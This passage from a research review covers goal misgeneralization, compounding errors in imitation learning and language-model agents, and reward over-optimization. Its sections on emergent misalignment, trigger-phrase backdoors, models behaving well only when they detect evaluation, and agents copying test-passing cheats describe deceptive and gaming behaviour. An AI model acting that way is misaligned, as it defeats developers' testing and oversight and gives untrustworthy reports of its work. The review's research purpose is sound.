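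Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that improvements which normally help a model generalize can make goal misgeneralization worse. They consider an agent that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and a learned reward model, which predicts how good each result will be. The agent chooses the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward.

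If the transition model is poor, the agent's plans fail and it behaves incompetently. A better transition model fixes that, but if the reward model consistently overrates some bad outcome, it also makes the agent more likely to bring that outcome about. Suppose the outcome loses 10 points. If the agent's plans succeed 20% of the time, the expected loss is 2 points. If better planning raises the success rate to 90%, the expected loss rises to 9 points. On familiar inputs, where the reward model is accurate, the same change raises the agent's score, so it would look like an improvement in ordinary testing.

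The argument is sound for an agent of this design, but it is less clear how far it applies to a single network with no separate reward model. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that such networks can learn to plan and to predict outcomes. They considered it an open question how much the networks of the time planned towards goals of their own, but they expected such planning to become much more extensive because it uses limited data efficiently.

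### Whether the agents have goals at all

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) objects that the experiments show only how a system behaves and do not establish that it has learned a goal. The system may instead follow a rule of thumb that worked in training. Hadshar judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak at the time, partly for this reason and partly because every example came from a demonstration rather than a deployed system, some with very crude differences between training and testing. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

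Studies of the coin agent's internal workings support the objection. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the critic's estimates favoured reaching the wall while the actor just moved right, and "get to the end of the level" did not quite describe either.

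The permeable wall also shows why the objection matters for predicting what an agent will do. "Move right" and "go to the wall" described the agent equally well on the earlier test levels, just as "get the coin" had fitted its behaviour in training. Any description of an agent's goal based only on its past behaviour may fail after the next shift.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the agent represents the coin. They trained two helper networks to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. The helper that received the game's images handed over control on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the agent's internal representation of each image did so on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and tended to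 do so near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation appears not to include the coin.

An agent that cannot represent a coin lacks an ability as well as the right goal, which makes malign failures harder to distinguish from benign ones. Hadshar gives a similar case, a network that learned to treat a ruler in a photograph as a sign of a cancerous lesion. One could call this competent pursuit of the wrong goal (finding rulers) or bad diagnosis.

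Shah and colleagues try to distinguish the two kinds of failure without reference to internal goals. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the model's behaviour fits some unintended goal and the model could do the intended task after a little extra tuning. The coin agent may meet this test. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's method to infer a reward for coins without any new reward from the game, and confirmed it with one bit of human feedback. Their agent got the coin on 71.70% of levels after 100,000 further training steps, compared with the 200 million steps originally used to train the standard agent.

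Hadshar also allows that the objection may not matter for safety, because a capable system that consistently acts as though it has the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever is going on inside it. That seems correct for harm under a shift that someone has already tested, but under an untested shift it matters a great deal whether the system would plan around new obstacles or just keep moving to the right.

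### Narrow flaws in language models

It can be hard to tell whether a language model's unwanted answer is a learner error. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have learned to give informative answers to harmless questions and then done the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the fault lay with the evaluator.

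Later experiments show more clearly how language models extend what they learn. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a small set of selected questions and about 6% of the time on a wider set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the selected questions.

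*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the experiment, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the request presented it as educational. The educational version shows that insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The models seem to have learned something from how the answers treated the user.

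Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it appears in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. It can result from a single rank-1 adapter, about the simplest change fine-tuning can make to a network. Unlike a model whose safety training someone has bypassed, an affected model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

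Emergent misalignment has no settled explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes it to the erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion may contribute, but alone it doesn't easily explain the harmless result with educational code, or the models that still refuse harmful requests. Another line of work examines which solutions training tends to reach. In 2026 Soligo and colleagues found that they could keep the misbehaviour narrow by penalising changes to the model's answers in other areas. Without the penalty, training tended to find the broad solution, which was more stable. On this account, emergent misalignment resembles the coin experiment, because the data fit both a narrow rule ("give bad medical advice") and a broad one ("give harmful answers"), and inductive biases favour the broad one.

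Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add that the effect is broad but uneven, and that some questions get much worse answers than others. Before fine-tuning, they could partly predict how misaligned a model's answers to a question would become from its internal activity on that question. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated questions. No training schedule they tried kept the model clearly better aligned elsewhere while teaching it the narrow task equally well.

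These results also bear on Christiano's argument about reused computation. A few thousand examples of insecure code are unlikely to have taught GPT-4o how to write malicious advice. It presumably learned that from the wide range of text in its earlier training, and fine-tuning made it more likely to use the ability.

### How much a small flaw can affect

Model C's fault affected only one kind of request, so only a shift towards that kind could make its errors common. Emergent misalignment shows that a flaw in one part of the training data can also affect a model's answers to other kinds of request. Suppose 1% of requests to a model concern code, and it answers all of them badly. If it answers everything else well, its error rate is 1%. If it also answers 6% of all other requests badly, its error rate is 6.9% without any shift.

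A flaw that spreads is easier to find, because a tester who asked 1,000 unrelated questions could expect about 60 bad answers. But Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. These models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the phrase was present. A tester who did not know the phrase would be in the same position as someone testing model C on ordinary requests.

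The insecure code was a narrow subject, but it made up all of the fine-tuning data. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a flaw affects a small share of a mixed dataset.

The share of flawed data poorly predicts the share of flawed behaviour. In the maze games, an agent's goal could stay the same even when several percent of its training examples were correct. Examples from a single subject changed the language models' answers in many others.

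### When deployment is itself the shift

A model may also behave differently because it can tell testing from use. In that case, every request in deployment may count as unfamiliar in the respect that matters, even if its subject is ordinary. The size of this shift depends on how well a model can distinguish the two settings. If it identifies them correctly with probability a on an equal mix of test inputs and real ones, then

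Total variation distance ≥ 2a − 1

If a model can tell test inputs from real ones with 99% accuracy, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.98. This distance is the only general limit on how much a shift can raise the error rate, so a model with no errors in testing could fail on 98% of real inputs. But a model can distinguish the two settings without behaving differently in them, so this calculation shows only how high the failure rate could be.

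A system can behave differently under evaluation without planning to deceive anyone. Ngo and colleagues mention an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. Some evolved to recognize when they were being evaluated and stopped their unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended. Selection favoured this response because organisms without it did worse.

Ngo and colleagues are more concerned about a model that does plan. If such a model has an unintended long-term goal and understands how its developers train it, behaving well in training serves that goal, because the developers are then more likely to deploy the model and less likely to change it. Once the model detects that training is over, it no longer has this reason to behave well. Even a small difference between training and deployment would be enough if it let the model tell them apart. High rewards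 in training would not correct the goal, because the goal leads the model to earn them.

To gather early evidence on whether a model can tell training from deployment, Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether news articles could have been in its training data. It classified all of them correctly. When explicit dates were removed, it still used clues such as a person having changed jobs. But recognizing recent news is easier than recognizing a test, and the experiment did not examine whether GPT-4 behaved differently as a result. Ngo and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, with the calendar date as the signal. In the largest models, this behaviour often survived later safety training. The experiment shows that such behaviour can persist once it exists, but not that ordinary training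 produces it.

Later models have shown more direct signs of test awareness. Developers and outside researchers have reported that some models write in their reasoning that they seem to be under evaluation. Such remarks do not show that a model behaves worse in use, but good results from a model that recognizes tests are weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Adding more tests that are just as easy to recognize would not make up for this.

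## How one error makes the next more likely

A model that takes many steps can shift its own inputs by making mistakes, so a low error rate on familiar steps can be a poor guide to how it will do on a long task. The number of mistakes can grow faster than the number of steps, and the mistakes can push the outcome in the same direction. Either can happen without the other, and most studies measure only one. To see why direction matters, suppose a bookkeeping program makes 100 errors of £1 each. If each error is equally likely to raise or lower the total, the total is typically off by about £10. If every error raises it, the total is off by £100.

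### Independent errors as a baseline

In the simplest case, a mistake has no effect on later steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. Then

Chance of finishing t steps = p^t

and the number of steps it can finish with probability s is

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the model finishes half of all tasks about 69 steps long. At 99.9%, it finishes half of those about 693 steps long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to show that a small gain in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. Likewise, anything that makes later steps slightly less accurate can greatly shorten the tasks it can complete.

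Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar rule roughly fitted results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. Ord's rule assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, completed half of the tasks that take a person 59 minutes. From that figure, the rule predicts that it would complete 80% of 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated that it reached 80% on 15-minute tasks.

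Later analyses, including one by Ord, suggested that an agent's chance of failing falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour of them, while the other half are hard, and the chance is 30%. On average, 60% of attempts survive the first hour and 45% survive two. The overall failure rate falls from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second because most of the remaining attempts are on easy tasks, even though the rate within each task stays constant. The same success rates could occur even if the failure rate rose within every task.

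Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the shared ones. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. Long tasks can therefore be harder from the start, so a low success rate on them is not by itself evidence that one error causes another. The greater variation between attempts that Hägele and colleagues found on long tasks is not by itself evidence of this either.

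### What a single slip can cost

The classic analysis of errors that affect later steps comes from imitation learning, which trains a learner to copy an expert's actions. The learner trains on the situations, or states, that the expert visited, but in deployment its own actions determine which states it visits.

Let e be the learner's error rate on the expert's states and T the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple argument for the worst case.

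1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1), because the t − 1 steps before it must all be correct.
2. That mistake takes the learner to a state the expert never visited, so it has learned nothing about how to get back.
3. It then gets every remaining step wrong, which makes T − t + 1 mistakes in total.

Adding up the possibilities gives

Expected mistakes = Σ (T − t + 1) · e(1 − e)^(t−1) ≤ T²e

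The bound holds because the sum has T terms, each at most T × e. With T = 100 and e = 0.001, the bound is 10 mistakes. The table compares the bound with the exact sum and with independent errors, all for e = 0.001.

| Steps | Expected mistakes if errors are independent | Expected mistakes if the learner never recovers | Bound, T²e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
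| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps doubles the number of mistakes for a learner whose mistakes are independent, but nearly quadruples it for a learner that never recovers. Both learners have a 0.1% error rate on the expert's states and a 9.5% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps. If one mistake is enough to ruin the task, they fail equally often. Compounding matters when every further wrong step does more damage, as when a car keeps driving after it has left the road.

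*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the bound formally and notes that some problems do show this quadratic growth. In one example, a model learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own previous prediction. With the same T and e, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes.

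Agents built on language models show a similar contrast between tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 attempts at tasks of different lengths. Among its three families of step-by-step tasks, success fell fastest with task length in a family where one wrong edit invalidates every later step, however well the model reasons afterwards.

The T²e bound concerns only the number or cost of mistakes. It is the same whether a lost learner turns left every time or turns left at some steps and right at others.

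### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects training examples from the states that the learner itself reaches.

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, perhaps with the expert taking over some of the time.
3. The expert labels every state that came up with the action it would have taken there.
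4. The learner trains again on all the examples collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

With DAgger, a learner that drifts towards the edge of a road gets examples of how to steer back, which a recording of a careful driver might never contain. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

The guarantee depends on how much one mistake costs if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If that cost is never more than u, then

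Extra cost ≤ u × T × e

Here e is the error rate on the states the learner visits, so it may be higher than in the earlier formula. If e is still 0.001 and the expert needs one step to recover, the bound for 100 steps is 0.1. If recovery takes five steps, the bound is 0.5. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that this last case limits every method. With a fixed number of practice runs, the loss on some problems grows with the square of the task's length, T, even if the learner can query the expert in any state it reaches. When such a learner enters a state that it never saw in practice, it has no data on what the expert would do there or where each action leads. If the learner is told in advance where actions lead, for example by an accurate simulator, the loss grows at most as T to the power 1.5. DAgger therefore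 helps a lot where mistakes are reversible, but it cannot keep the loss from an irreversible mistake small.

### Braking that leads to more braking

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how a learner can get stuck in a mistake. A self-driving car learns from recordings of a human driver approaching a yellow light. The driver considers the timing of the light and any pedestrians, but the driver's previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly, because people who are braking usually keep braking. The learner therefore comes to rely on the previous action. It does very well on recorded data, where the previous action is always the driver's. On the road, the previous action is the learner's own, so when it eventually brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

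A simple calculation shows how much the outcome depends on recovery. Suppose the car brakes wrongly with probability e after a correct action and with probability r after a wrong one. In the long run,

Share of wrong actions = e / (1 − r + e)

Suppose a learner errs with probability e = 0.001 after a correct action and r = 0.9 after a wrong one. About 1% of its actions are then wrong. With r = 0.99 the share is 9%, and with r = 0.999 it is 50%. A test on the recordings would show an error rate of 0.1% in all three cases, because the previous action in a recording is never wrong.

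In each of these many errors, the car stops where it should have kept going. The errors are all alike because of the feature the learner relies on, and relying on a different feature could produce wrong actions that vary.

Other researchers had attributed such failures to confusion about cause and effect. Spencer and colleagues disagree, because the learner observes all of the relevant variables in the standard examples. With unlimited, sufficiently varied data and a flexible enough model, it would learn the right rule. They regard the failure as ordinary distribution shift, made worse by feedback, and divide imitation problems into three regimes:

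- **Easy:** the learner's model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. More data can bring e down to zero, and then nothing is left to compound.
- **Hard:** the model cannot match the expert exactly, and the learner can reach states the expert never visits. The density ratio is then infinite, and T²e growth is unavoidable in the worst case unless the expert can answer queries.
- **Goldilocks:** the model cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so no state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert.

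In the Goldilocks regime, plain imitation satisfies

Extra cost ≤ min(T × C × u × e, T²e)

The first expression applies the maximum density ratio to a sequence of steps. The learner's error rate on its own states is at most C × e, it takes T steps, and each mistake adds at most u to the cost. If T = 100, e = 0.001 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1 when C = 10. When C = 300, this bound rises to 30, so the other bound of 10 applies instead.

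Spencer and colleagues also propose a way to remove C from the bound without querying the expert again. They use a simulator to find which states the learner visits, and training gives more weight to the recorded examples from those states. This can work only if the recordings contain such examples, which the researchers speculate is true for many practical problems. They also found that plain imitation did very well on the field's usual benchmarks, which fall in the easy regime, so success on those benchmarks is little evidence that a method can handle compounding errors.

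### When length stops mattering, and when it matters more

The T²e bound multiplies two quantities, the chance of making any mistake, which is at most T × e, and the cost of being lost, which is at most T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the chance of any mistake need not grow with the length of the task. They compare whole attempts instead of single steps. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert visit the same states, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. If the total reward for the task is at most R, then a disagreement costs at most R. For a deterministic expert, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

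Loss ≤ 8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and M is the number of policies, or rules for acting, that the learner can choose from. T does not appear. For example, with 1,000 demonstrations, 1,000 possible policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most about 0.085, whether the task has ten steps or 10,000.

For the result to hold, the learner must train with logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models, which penalizes it for giving the expert's action a low probability. One of the available policies must match the expert exactly, as in Spencer and colleagues' easy regime. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, because if each step needs its own policy, longer tasks leave more to learn. If every step earns a separate reward, R grows with T and so does the loss, though only linearly.

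Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not increase the learner's loss in experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. Each learner had the same kind of network as its expert, so it could in principle match the expert. In a third task, closing sequences of brackets in the right order, longer sequences required a more complex expert, and the loss rose. The theory removes a penalty that earlier researchers had considered inherent in long tasks, but errors may still compound in a model that cannot match its expert, and its loss can again grow with the length of the task.

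The argument also fails when actions are continuous, like the angle of a robot's joint. A learner can choose the same chess move as an expert, but it will almost never choose exactly the same angle, so it disagrees slightly at nearly every step. How far it ends up from the expert then depends on whether these small deviations grow or shrink. A one-millimetre deviation that grew by 10% a step would reach almost 14 metres after 100 steps, while one that shrank by 10% a step would soon be negligible.

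*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially even in systems where disturbances die away quickly, whether or not the expert is steering. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and a learner with too little data to tell which system it is in. Each expert stabilizes its own system but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not copy either expert. A smooth, deterministic learner that copies the demonstrations well must therefore destabilize one of the systems.

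Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid this growth. Plain imitation works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. More complex policies can also help, such as diffusion policies, which generate actions with controlled randomness, and action chunking, in which the robot carries out several planned actions before looking again. In a simulation of a hard case, diffusion policies kept deviations smaller than plain imitation did, and action chunking reduced them further. But if the system is unstable without the expert, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues measured the size of the deviations, which can grow even if different attempts go wrong in different directions.

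### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model trained on human text also learns by imitation. In training it predicts the next word from words that people wrote, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output, including any errors.

Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of those errors with a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. The dictionary and the plan were in the prompt, so the model needed no outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this first experiment, had made an error in more than half of its attempts. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

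The model's accuracy fell as the turns went on. Either the long context or its earlier errors could have caused this. To tell which, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that had a chosen error rate, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Otherwise, one wrong total would make every later answer wrong, even if the model made no new mistakes.

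Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is possibly because the model continues the pattern in its context, and a context full of errors makes another error more likely.

The effect also appeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history but did worse as the error rate in the history rose. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from the context reduced the effect.

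Qwen3 models that reasoned step by step before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to complete tasks instead of continuing text. The models also did not refer to their earlier answers while reasoning. The experiment counted the models' errors but did not measure whether their totals tended to be too high or too low.

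Reasoning does not always protect a model from errors already in its context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on one set and hardly changed on another. The researchers had selected problems that good models solve only some of the time, so the effect is probably smaller on easy ones.

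The two results are compatible because Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models could ignore their earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told theirs to examine a wrong solution to the problem they had to solve. Labelling the solution as wrong did not restore the models' accuracy. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answer, its accuracy gradually declined, but taking a majority vote over separate attempts improved accuracy.

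A wrong step does not always lead to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted an error into a correct chain of reasoning and had the model continue from there. According to an AI judge, the model reached the right answer without acknowledging the error in 45% of cases, corrected it in 27%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%. Under a simpler set of scoring rules, the share carried through to a wrong answer was 43%, so this figure depends heavily on the scoring method.

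In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to recover from artificial mistakes, which are easy to generate, and found no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. The models corrected artificial errors better than their own, and often repeated their own errors even after noticing them. The artificial errors covered the models' real ones well, so a lack of similar examples does not fully explain the failure. The result supports the reasoning behind DAgger, that a learner needs to practise on the mistakes it actually makes.

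### Errors that keep their direction

Cheng and colleagues also measured whether new errors resemble old ones. They used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, and the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how different the two attempts are. After seeing a wrong attempt, models wrote solutions that were closer to it in structure than those they wrote without seeing it. So the wrong attempt affected what the models tried as well as how often they failed. However, similar structure doesn't show that the errors go in the same direction, since two similar expressions can miss 24 on opposite sides, one above it and one below.

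*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026), a follow-up to Sinha and colleagues' work, shows an error that keeps the same direction. Serval gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of up to 400 records to process without step-by-step reasoning. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag the code if it had already seen it. Over 20 runs and 8,000 records, the count was never wrong.

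Serval then raised one count in the model's history to ten above its true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still exactly ten too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 records later. These later answers would be correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, because each adds one to the previous count. The single error therefore made many outputs wrong without making new slips more likely.

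When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to that count within one or two records. A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, irrelevant text before each message caused errors in the count, and Serval gave one reminder after the first error. Of the 15 runs with errors, eight returned to the true count for at least five records, but four of those eight went wrong again. The reminders came from the test program, which had the true count, and a deployed system would need its own reliable source for it.

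Other errors in the ledger became more common without an earlier error to prompt them. The model's rate of first mistakes in flagging repeated codes rose about sixfold after record 200, partly because some repeats were by then much further from the original. The rate still rose when Serval counted only records with no earlier error of any kind, which self-conditioning cannot explain, though that analysis rests on five late errors on each of two machines.

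A model's earlier answer can also influence its answer to a different question. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong fixed the first answer as "yes" or "no" and measured how this changed the odds of "yes" to the second question.

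In every model, removing a single direction in the model's internal activity, shared across topics, left at most 17% of the effect. The effect is systematic, but in most instruction-tuned models the same change along this direction made "yes" more likely for some questions and less likely for others. The experiment did not count errors, since many of the questions were matters of opinion. It shows how an early answer could systematically bias later errors, whether or not it makes them more frequent.

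### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents work in teams, one agent's error can become another agent's input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong value that the test expected.

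Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The check was a biased evaluator because it accepted code that passed the faulty test. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone and were given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

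Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Teams that produced a cheat may have had problems that made cheating more likely, so the experiments with planted cheats are better evidence. One planted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did.

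Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, 68% of agents still copied it, down from 96%. Agents seem to treat the label "accepted" partly as permission, since they often mentioned it in their reasoning. But agents can also learn from the record how to pass the test, which could explain why they copied rejected cheats.

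The effect carried over to new work, though mainly within one conversation. Of the agents that had first seen a record with an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. On a second problem, the cheating did not spread to any of the 3,055 agents.

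Warnings helped most when they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat before the system had labelled the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came after the system had labelled it "accepted". In the networks, warnings kept the cheating rate at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent.

Vaid measured how many agents cheated, and the experiments' design largely fixed the direction of their errors. Every cheat made the same faulty test pass, so a second agent's code would tend to confirm the first agent's mistake instead of exposing it. The experiments also show that testing agents one at a time can miss a shift, because such tests never include a teammate's accepted cheat. GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate was 7% when it worked alone and 96% after a single example. It is less clear how often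 this would happen in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

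## Distribution shift compared with optimization against a flawed evaluator

Optimization against an evaluator is a kind of distribution shift. New users change how often a model receives each input, while optimization changes how often it produces each output. Either change can make rare errors common. But optimization favours outputs the evaluator scores highly, including those it overrates, whereas new users arrive for reasons unrelated to the errors.

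Let π₀(y) be the probability of output y before optimization and s(y) the evaluator's score for it. Developers usually want to raise the average score without moving the model too far from its original behaviour, and they measure that distance by the KL divergence. According to Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the best trade-off multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential function of its score:

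π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β · s(y)) / Z

Here β is the optimization pressure, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this formula, because calculating Z would require summing over every possible output.

The density ratio is exp(β · s(y)) / Z, so it rises with the score. The effect on the average of any quantity f, such as the length of an answer, follows in three steps:

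1. The logarithm of π_β(y) changes with β at the rate s(y) − E_β[s], where E_β is the average under π_β.
2. The average of f therefore changes at the rate E_β[f · (s − E_β[s])].
3. This expression is the covariance of f and s.

Rate of change of E_β[f] = Cov_β(f, s)

Slightly stronger optimization therefore raises the average of any quantity that is positively correlated with the score. The identity for shifted inputs has the same form, with the density ratio in place of the score.

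Now suppose the score is the output's true value v plus an independent evaluator error z. Since exp(β(v + z)) = exp(βv) · exp(βz), the reweighting treats v and z separately and they stay independent. Then

Rate of change of E_β[z] = Cov_β(z, v + z) = Var_β(z)

Variance is never negative, so the average error rises as long as the error varies. By the same argument, the average true value rises at a rate equal to its own variance.

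For example, let v and z each be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Reweighting moves the mean of a normal distribution by β times its variance. With β = 2, the average value and the average error each rise by 2, so the average score rises by 4, and half of that increase is error. The KL divergence is β² × Var(s) / 2 = 4 × 2 / 2 = 4 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At the same KL divergence, a perfect evaluator would have raised the average value by 2.83. The gain with the flawed evaluator is about 30% smaller, but the outputs still improve.

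### Why the true value can fall

Evaluator errors do more damage when they cluster in low-value outputs. Suppose an evaluator scores 99.9% of outputs exactly right, and the values of those outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The other 0.1% are each worth −5, but the evaluator scores them all as 5.

| Pressure, β | Share of overrated outputs | Average score | Average true value |
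|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 75% | 4.2 | −3.2 |

The score rises throughout, while the true value rises a little and then collapses. The overrated outputs correspond to the rare requests that model C always gets wrong. They are also the kind of badly misrated region that Wentworth worried about.

Khalaf and colleagues tested a flaw of this kind with 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the proxy (the score used for selection) equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. They then used best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the evaluator picks the highest-scoring one. If the flaw affects the top 5% of responses, a single answer has a 5% chance of falling in the flawed region, but the best of 50 has a 92% chance. As n grew, the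 true reward of the selected answers eventually declined.

They also state a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once as pressure rises. This is too strong, because the reward can turn twice. Suppose answers are worth 1 if their score lies between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average value is then 0.09 for a single answer, 0.72 for the best of 20, 0.32 for the best of 200 and almost 1 for the best of 10,000. Still, experiments usually show a simple rise and fall.

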